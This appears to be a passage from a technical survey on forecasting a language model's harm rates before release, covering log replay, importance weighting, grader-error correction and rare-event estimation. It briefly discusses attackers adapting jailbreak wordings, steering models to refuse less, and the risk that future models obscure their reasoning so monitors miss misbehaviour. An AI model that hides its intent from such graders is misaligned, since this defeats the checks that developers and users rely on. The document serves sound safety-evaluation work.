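When a product gains a tool, the candidate model's conversations contain tool results that no logged conversation could have contained. A developer can give more weight to logged prompts where the tool would be useful, but the log still does not show what the tool would return or what users would do next. Simulated tools can supply some of this information. The developer can also give the tool to the old model first, so that the log includes its use before the model changes.

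Changes to system prompts are easier to handle because the developer writes the prompts. The developer can treat the new prompt as part of the candidate policy and substitute it for the old one in every prefix before replay. This requires only the text of the new prompt, with no weights on users' messages. The forecast is valid only for that prompt, so the developer has to repeat the replay when the prompt changes. But businesses that build products on a model write their own system prompts, which the developer cannot know in advance.

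### Attackers who adapt

Attackers keep the prompts that work, so the log contains attacks selected for success against the old model. Attacks after release will depend on the candidate model's weaknesses.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 logged prompts are attacks. The old model complies with 20 of them and the candidate with 2, so replay predicts that the harm rate will fall from 20 to 2 per 100,000 prompts. If attackers then all switch to a new wording that works half the time, the rate will be 50 per 100,000. Reweighting cannot predict this increase because the new wording is not in the log. Testers who attack the candidate can find out whether such wordings exist, but not how many people will use them.

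Figures from Williams and colleagues suggest that adaptation can be slow. In the category of non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7 percent of OpenAI's challenging prompts and GPT-5.4 failed on none, yet the rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Replaying GPT-5.2's prefixes gave almost the same rate, so existing prompts were enough to explain it, without attackers switching to new methods. This is one category, measured in the second and third weeks after release, and determined attackers may need longer to adapt.

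### Users who learn what the new model can do

Ordinary users also adapt. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested this with image models, in an experiment that closely resembles prefix replay. The experiment randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts, and gave them at least ten attempts to recreate a target image. Participants with plain DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2 on a scale of similarity to the target.

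Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced a gain of 0.0084, about half the total. The rest came from the DALL-E 3 group's prompts, which were 24 percent longer on average. Replaying the old prompts would therefore have missed about half the gain. The participants had adapted within 25 minutes.

Studies of everyday use find much slower change. In the Copilot data, the complexity of an individual's messages rose by 6 to 10 percent over six months. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, which Hicke and Tomlinson attribute to new users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that people keep trying new kinds of request but rarely new ways of phrasing them. Šekrst and Karlić's *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a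 shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to letting the model infer it. Different people may have written the two sets, so this shift could also come from a change in who uses the product.

Participants in the image experiment could earn a cash bonus and saw the result of every attempt. Most chat users have less reason to experiment, so in the first weeks after a release, users' adaptation probably matters less than the arrival of new users. But people who want something the model refuses to give do have a reason to experiment, and they account for much of the harm rate.

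If users adapt to the candidate by writing longer or less explicit prompts, reweighting could help because the log already contains some prompts like these. To estimate the weights, a developer would need several weeks of prompts from people randomly assigned to the candidate. If people chose the candidate themselves, differences in their prompts could reflect who chose it as well as how they adapted to it.

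### When users choose the model

Many products let users choose among models. Suppose two models behave identically, each giving 200 harmful replies per 100,000 to people looking for trouble and 10 per 100,000 to everyone else. If people looking for trouble send 5 percent of one model's messages and 20 percent of the other's, the logged harm rates are 19.5 and 48 per 100,000. Model choice is then *confounded*, meaning that something about the users affects both which model they pick and the outcome.

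Replaying both models on the same prefixes removes this difference if the score depends only on the text. It is not enough if users score the replies themselves, or if the outcome is what they did afterwards, because their hidden traits then affect the score directly. Jin and Syrgkanis proved in May 2026 that replay plus a small randomised experiment is sufficient in that case. Let q(x,a) be the average score if everyone with context x received model a. Then

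q(x,a) = E[g(x,M)],

where M is an output obtained by replaying model a on x, and g(x,m) is the average score that output m received in context x during the experiment. Averaging q over contexts gives the model's value. The observational log does not appear in the formula. It can reduce the error in estimating g, but the comparison is valid without it.

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models to users at random.
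- Replay produces outputs with the same probabilities as live use, and the experiment covers the outputs that replay can produce.
- The same output, shown to the same kind of user in the same context, has the same distribution of scores in the log, in the experiment and after release.
- Given the context and the model, the user's hidden traits do not affect the output.
- The contexts in the experiment have the same distribution as those in the population of interest.

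Random assignment makes the hidden traits independent of the model, and the fourth assumption makes them independent of the output too. The people who saw a given output in the experiment are then typical of everyone with that context, so their average score applies to that whole group. Replay measures how often each model produces each output.

Multi-turn conversations violate the fourth assumption. Suppose x is the request for help with a message to a former colleague and M is the rest of the conversation. M then depends on how angry the user is, because an angry user asks for the nastier version. An analyst could instead treat each prefix as a new context and only the next reply as M. Hidden traits such as anger then no longer affect M directly, but the prefixes depend on which model wrote the earlier replies, which violates the fifth assumption. Correcting for that would again require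 the distribution ratio.

The theorem also covers only models that were in the experiment, so some users must receive the candidate before the method can evaluate it. Estimating a harm rate with a fixed grader does not require g, but the experiment would still be useful for learning who uses the candidate and how they react to it.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating g. One benchmark task was to recommend the best of 20 summarisation systems for each news article. Four of the methods use the log in very different ways.

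| Method | Extra loss from poor recommendations, compared with the best method | Typical error in a system's average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 7.9% | 0.048 |
| Experiment only | 8.8% | 0.084 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| Text features learned from the log, scores from the experiment | 77.6% | 0.020 |

(The two columns come from different sets of sample sizes.)

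The method that was worst at recommending systems was the best at estimating their average scores, which is closer to what a harm forecast requires. Even so, its error of 0.020 would be 2,000 per 100,000 replies, far too large for rare harms. With only 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone gave recommendations about as good as those from any method that also used 20,000 logged scores. In a second benchmark, on software repairs, the best method depended on how much the score rewarded fixing the bug.

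These tests provide little evidence about natural confounding, because Jin and Syrgkanis sampled both the "log" and the "experiment" from the same stored outputs.

Without an experiment, a developer can calculate *sensitivity bounds*. These assume a limit, Γ, on how much hidden traits can change the odds that a user picks a model, compared with the average for users in the same visible context. For a rare harm, the rate if everyone used that model would be within a factor of Γ of the logged rate. If the logged rate is 40 per 100,000 and Γ = 2, that rate would be between 20 and 80 per 100,000. The developer cannot determine Γ from the log, so the bounds are only as credible as the assumed limit.

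### Grader error and its correction

Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of harmful replies, which is its sensitivity r, and wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate f. If J is the true harm rate, the grader reports

R = r · J + f · (1 − J).

A true rate of 20 per 100,000 appears as 0.8 × 20 + 10 = 26, and a true rate of 10 appears as 18. The candidate has halved the harm, but the reported rate falls by less than a third. Solving for J gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

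J = (R − f) / (r − f).

For the reported 26, this is 16 per 100,000 divided by 0.7999, which is 20 again.

False positives matter most when harm is rare, because they can multiply the reported rate, while missed cases can lower it by at most the share missed. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has measured harmful content on Pinterest daily for over a year. They note that when the true rate is 0.1 percent, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate, f, exceeds about a tenth of the reported rate. In the example, f is 38 percent of the reported rate.

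Label audits, in which people relabel some of the graded replies, supply r and f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when people have checked n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful replies:

[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − J)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ + J² · r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)².

With 200,000 graded replies and exactly known grader error rates, the standard error in the example is 4.5 per 100,000. If those rates are instead estimated from an audit of 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful replies, the standard error rises to about 13 per 100,000, nearly all of it from uncertainty about f. The audit would need about 77,000 harmless replies to add no more variance than the sampling does.

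Having people check every flagged reply takes much less work and removes the need to estimate f separately. The grader would flag about 52 of the 200,000 replies, and reviewers would confirm about 32 as harmful, or 16 per 100,000. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimated harm rate of 20 per 100,000.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the harmful replies that the grader misses are among the unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged replies would contain 0.4 missed replies on average. If a developer instead tests the grader on a convenient collection of known harmful replies, the result may not apply to the replies in the forecast. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their audits from the same probability sample as the measurement. With reweighted logs, the audit must use the same weights, since a false positive on a heavily weighted reply shifts the estimate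 more.

When a grader has low sensitivity, a low measured harm rate can be meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed automatic judge of transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one case it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a rate from zero flags.

Even a fixed grader's error rates can change with the model it grades, as in Landesberg and Narayan's audit. Suppose the true rate falls from 20 per 100,000 for the old model to 10 for the candidate, but f rises from 10 to 20, perhaps because the candidate quotes offensive text more often when explaining why it is offensive. The reported rate then rises from 26 to 28. Correcting both reported rates with the old model's error rates gives 20 and 22.5, so the candidate still looks worse than the old model.

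*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an automatic judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. An estimator that used separate human labels for each model restored the right order but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points.

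People therefore have to label a sample of the candidate's replies as well as the old model's, which replay makes possible before release. This labelling is particularly important for graders that read hidden reasoning because, as Williams and colleagues warn, future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. The grader would then miss more of the same misbehaviour, and the reported rate would fall even though the model had not improved.

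## Rare harms and upper limits on the harm rate

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both the best estimate of its harm rate and how high the rate could plausibly be. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 is reassuring if the true rate is unlikely to exceed 30, but not if it could be 300. For the most serious harms, the forecast will often be zero, in which case only the upper limit is informative.

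### Counting harmful replies in an unweighted sample

Suppose a developer grades n independent replies from the candidate and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is J, the chance of this result is (1 − J)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when J is about 3/n. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The same reasoning gives the limit when the developer finds one or more harmful replies.

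| Harmful replies among 200,000 | Best guess per 100,000 | 95% upper limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 59 |

This method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and a developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to bring the upper limit down to that rate. Williams and colleagues, whose threshold for detecting new misbehaviour was about 3 per 100,000, write that traditional evaluations remain crucial for tail risks. They add half a case to every count before comparing rates, so zero cases in 200,000 replies become 0.25 per 100,000. That is a reasonable best guess, but the upper limit is six times as high.

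These limits account only for sampling error, not for errors in the test environment. For calculator hacking, the upper limit would therefore have been about 4 per 100,000, roughly a ninth of the actual rate. The limits also need adjusting for grader error. If the grader catches only 80 percent of harmful replies, the limit after a sample with no flagged replies rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

### How weights widen the limit

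With importance-weighted labels from the log, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

(J · w̄ − J²) / n,

where w̄ is the average importance ratio of the candidate's harmful replies. The J² term is negligible for rare harms, so n logged replies are worth about n/w̄ fresh ones. In the earlier example of 500-token replies, w̄ was 145 and the standard error 60 per 100,000. But if the old model was ten times as likely as the candidate to write the harmful replies, w̄ is 0.1 and each logged reply is worth ten fresh ones. The developer has to estimate w̄ from the harmful replies in the log, however, so a log that lacks the most heavily weighted ones makes the standard error too low as well as the forecast.

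The rule of three also gains a factor of c if no weight can exceed c, because the candidate's harm rate is then at most c times the old model's. If a log of n replies contains no harmful ones, the upper limit is 3/n for the old model's harm rate and 3c/n for the candidate's. For 200,000 replies and c = 50, the candidate's limit is 75 per 100,000. But if a reply has 500 tokens and each token's ratio can reach 1.1, c is about 5 × 10²⁰, and the log does not rule out any harm rate.

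### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) bound a policy's expected return from below, aiming for a limit that does not depend on the largest possible weight. They assume that the logged sequences are independent and that the logging probabilities are known. They scale each sequence's return to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the product of the sequence's importance ratios, and use a concentration inequality to limit how far the average can be from its true value.

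Standard inequalities give limits too loose to be useful here. In one test, a car had to climb a hill within 20 steps. The weighted return could not be negative and could exceed a billion, but across 100,000 logged sequences its average was 0.191 and its largest value was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the possible range, gave a 95 percent lower limit of −5,831,000. A version that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703.

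Thomas and colleagues' solution is to cap every weighted return at a value c. This can only reduce the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the true one. With V for the variance of the capped returns and δ for the accepted chance of error, the limit is

capped average − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

They choose the cap, c, using a twentieth of the data and compute the limit from the rest. On the hill problem, a cap of about 100 gave a lower limit of 0.154. In a simulation of online advertising, they needed 2 million sequences to show with 95 percent confidence that a new policy was better than the old one. The new policy's true click rate was about 12 percent higher.

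Capping weighted harm labels would lower the forecast, as clipping does. A developer should instead give harmless replies a reward of 1, compute a lower limit on the harmless rate, and subtract it from 1 to get an upper limit on the harm rate. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower limit remains valid without coverage, since replies that the old model could not write add nothing to the average. This method counts all such replies as harmful, so any error from missing coverage overstates the harm rate.

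The drawback is a wide interval, because the noise in the weights of all the harmless replies now affects the limit. With 200,000 replies and a harm rate of 50 per 100,000, the upper limit is about 68 per 100,000 if the two models are identical. If they differ at a single token, with a mean squared weight of 1.01, the limit rises to about 117, even though the effective sample size is still 99 percent of the number of replies. For 100-token replies with a mean squared weight of 2.7, the variance term alone adds about 800 per 100,000.

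Another bound, from *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), requires only that the mean squared weight be finite, and its interval widens with the square root of that mean. With a mean square of 145 and 200,000 replies, the interval at 95 percent confidence is about 12 percentage points wide. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower limit for self-normalised weights that was tighter than its main competitors, but it covers only single decisions.

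Strict intervals are usually too conservative, so practitioners use normal approximations, according to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Another option is the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the log. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites evidence that approximate bootstrap limits need about a tenth as much data as strict ones. Both methods use the log to estimate how much the weighted labels vary, and this estimate is unreliable when the log contains few harmful replies.

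### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) gives upper and lower limits on a policy's discounted value without using the logging probabilities. It starts from the same equation for weights and values as the other DICE estimators. Every logged transition normally counts equally in this equation. The CoinDICE interval runs from the lowest to the highest policy value that can result when some transitions count slightly more and others slightly less, within a fixed distance of equal counting.

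The paper proves that the probability that its 95 percent interval contains the true value approaches 95 percent as the log grows, provided that the transitions are independent, the features can represent the Q-values, and the equation has a unique solution. The paper also derives a correction for finite logs, but leaves it out of the experiments because it was too conservative.

In 200 trials per setting on a two-armed bandit and two small grid-based tasks, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended and were narrower than those from importance sampling. On a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network, the intervals contained the "true" value less often than intended, which Dai and colleagues attribute to difficulties in optimisation. For the robot arm's "true" value, they used the median estimate from many networks trained on the same log, so the test did not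 count any error those networks shared.

Large ratios widen this interval much as they widen an ordinary one. With a forecast of 50 per 100,000 and a standard error of 60, the interval would run from zero to nearly 170. It also measures only sampling error, so for conversations it omits the bias that arises when the features summarize different histories the same way.

### Harms that the log does not contain

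If the old model never produced a certain harm in the log, every logged label for that harm is 0. Multiplying these labels by importance ratios or distribution ratios still gives 0, so the forecast, its estimated variance and every bootstrap resample are 0. CoinDICE's large-sample interval shrinks to the point 0, because reweighting the transitions can't change an average of zeros. TD learning and fitted Q evaluation have no examples of harm to learn from, so they also estimate 0, and a doubly robust estimator adds a correction of 0 to that estimate.

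Suppose the old model produces a harm once in 100 million replies and the candidate produces it once in 2,000. Coverage holds, and importance weighting is right on average. But only about one in 500 logs of 200,000 replies would contain an example of the harm. That log would typically give a forecast of 25 percent, because its single harmful reply has a weight of 50,000, and the other 499 would give a forecast of zero. Neither forecast is usable, since the candidate's true rate is 0.05 percent.

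The developer cannot detect this from the importance weights, because the effective sample size may be high if the models agree on nearly everything else. A larger log from the same model would help only if it were hundreds of times larger, whereas 10,000 replies from the candidate would contain about five harmful ones. The developer therefore has to sample from the candidate to find such a harm, and the remaining problem is how to do so with fewer samples.

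### Low-probability estimation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) consider how to estimate the probability that a language model, given inputs from a specified distribution, produces an output with a certain property, when that probability is too low to estimate by random sampling. They point out that a sample average of zero does not show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

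"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as its top choice. The true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, were measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate. It searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for finding them more often than random sampling would. Activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations and extends it into the tail, was less accurate but still beat random sampling. Activation extrapolation may be needed when inputs that produce the token are too hard to find, because importance sampling then gives an estimate of zero.

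Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed that the best method also depends on how heavily each kind of error counts. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of one in a million becomes, say, six steps of one in ten. It often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted for much more, which is closer to the situation of a developer setting an upper limit.

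Single tokens and random strings are far from harmful replies to real users. The methods that followed work with whole replies.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a small set of test prompts. For each prompt they measure its elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour. This is hπ(s) for a single state. They convert it to a score,

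ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score on the other axis. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of many more prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The negative base-10 logarithm of p falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the straight line reduces it by another third for each further factor of ten in rarity. The forecast p is then about 0.2 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000.

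Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, extrapolating from between 100 and 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method gives a best guess without an interval, and a developer who treated it as an upper limit would have been wrong in the 34 percent of cases where the forecast was too low.

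Most of the tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test with sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts after release, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the tail. New users or adaptive attackers would violate the first assumption, and ten points are too few to check the second.

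### Sampling from a less safe version of the candidate

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, but they choose the model that generates the data. They make the candidate less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample replies from this altered model. They weight each reply by its probability under the real candidate divided by its probability under the altered model. Harmful replies are common in the sample and have weights far below 1, so w̄ is small and the variance is low.

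Suppose the candidate's reply to a prompt is harmful once in 10,000 times, and half of the altered model's replies are harmful. If all the harmful replies had the same weight, that weight would be 0.0002, and 500 replies from the altered model would give the candidate's harm rate with a standard error of about 4 percent of its value. A sample of 500 replies from the candidate itself would probably contain no harmful ones. In practice the weights vary, so Angell and colleagues keep the two models close by mixing the candidate's token probabilities into the altered model's. They can also switch to the candidate itself after the first few tokens, which makes the probability ratio 1 for every later token.

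One paper tested five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 313 harmful requests. Llama gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always picked the most likely token, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 samples. Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The evidence below that is thin, because at 10⁻⁴ a set of 10,000 brute-force samples contains one harmful reply on average, and the comparison left out requests for which brute force found none. The paper lists estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too low to check by brute-force sampling.

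The method is unbiased if the altered model can produce every reply the candidate can, which mixing formally guarantees. But if the candidate produces a kind of harm that the added vector does not make more common, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn requests and models without hidden reasoning, so the weights could again vary too much for models that reason at length.

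*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not the altered one. The method periodically shifts the sampling budget toward unfinished replies where the model's internal activations suggest that harm is more likely. The paper reports better efficiency and reliability on safety tasks.

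### Interpolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but extrapolate instead of weighting. Before each token, they average the two models' raw scores for every possible next token, giving the original model a share α and the less safe one the rest. At low α, the mixture often complies with harmful requests. They measure the compliance rate at several values of α, fit a straight line to its logarithm where the rate is below 50 percent, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

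Suppose the mixture complies 10 percent of the time at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8. Extending this tenfold drop per step gives a forecast of 0.001 percent for the original model, at α = 1. If the rate falls only about threefold per step over the last two steps, the true rate is about 0.01 percent, ten times the forecast. Pernice and Aranguri found the straight-line relationship between α and the logarithm of the rate empirically, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

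Pernice and Aranguri tested Qwen 3 4B on 200 harmful prompts, with 100,000 replies to each as the reference. Among prompts that drew no compliance in 100 replies, their method separated those with at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those with none. It matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. This result measures how well the method ranks prompts. They report no overall error for the estimated rates, so the 30-fold saving does not carry over to a harm forecast. The method also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the less safe model without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

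### Choosing which logged prefixes to replay

The harm rate depends on both the prompts and the replies, and these methods mostly start from prompts chosen to be harmful. Angell and colleagues leave ordinary users' prompts to future work. Prefix replay already uses a sample of those prompts, but Williams and colleagues draw it uniformly, so they generate most of the replies for conversations with almost no risk.

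Stratified sampling would divide the logged prefixes into groups and replay more from the risky ones. The harm rate on the log's prefixes is Σ pⱼhⱼ, where pⱼ is a group's share of the log and hⱼ is the candidate's harm rate in that group. The estimate is most precise when each group's number of replies is proportional to pⱼ · √(hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)). *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the best design depends on labels that aren't available before sampling, so a developer would have to start with guesses from a pilot run or a classifier that takes little compute.

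Suppose a classifier marks 2 percent of prefixes as risky. The candidate's harm rate is 2.4 percent on those and 2 per 100,000 on the rest, or about 50 per 100,000 overall. Sampling 20,000 prefixes uniformly gives a standard error of 16 per 100,000. The best allocation of 20,000 replies, about 8,200 to risky prefixes and 11,800 to the others, reduces the standard error to 5 per 100,000. Uniform sampling would need about 180,000 replies to match that.

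The upper limit improves much less. The 11,800 replies to prefixes that the classifier labels safe will probably contain no harm, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 25 per 100,000 for that group. Adding the limits for the two groups gives roughly 79 per 100,000, compared with 85 for uniform sampling. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the conversations labeled safe, where a new kind of harm would be hardest to anticipate.

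A developer could use altered models for those prefixes. As in ordinary replay, it is better to use computing power on new prefixes than on repeated replies to the same ones, especially since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude. One weighted reply per prefix is enough for an unbiased estimate of the overall rate.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a safeguard that would suit this design. Its method learns which inputs tend to cause failures and samples them more often, but also draws some inputs from the original distribution to keep the weights bounded. If a developer drew half of the prefixes uniformly and took half of the replies from the unaltered candidate, each choice would contribute a factor of at most 2 to the weight, so no weight could exceed 4. If a sample of n = 200,000 replies then contained no harmful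 ones, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 12/n, or 6 per 100,000. That is four times the limit of 1.5 per 100,000 that plain replay would give, but the developer would have a better chance of finding a rare harm.
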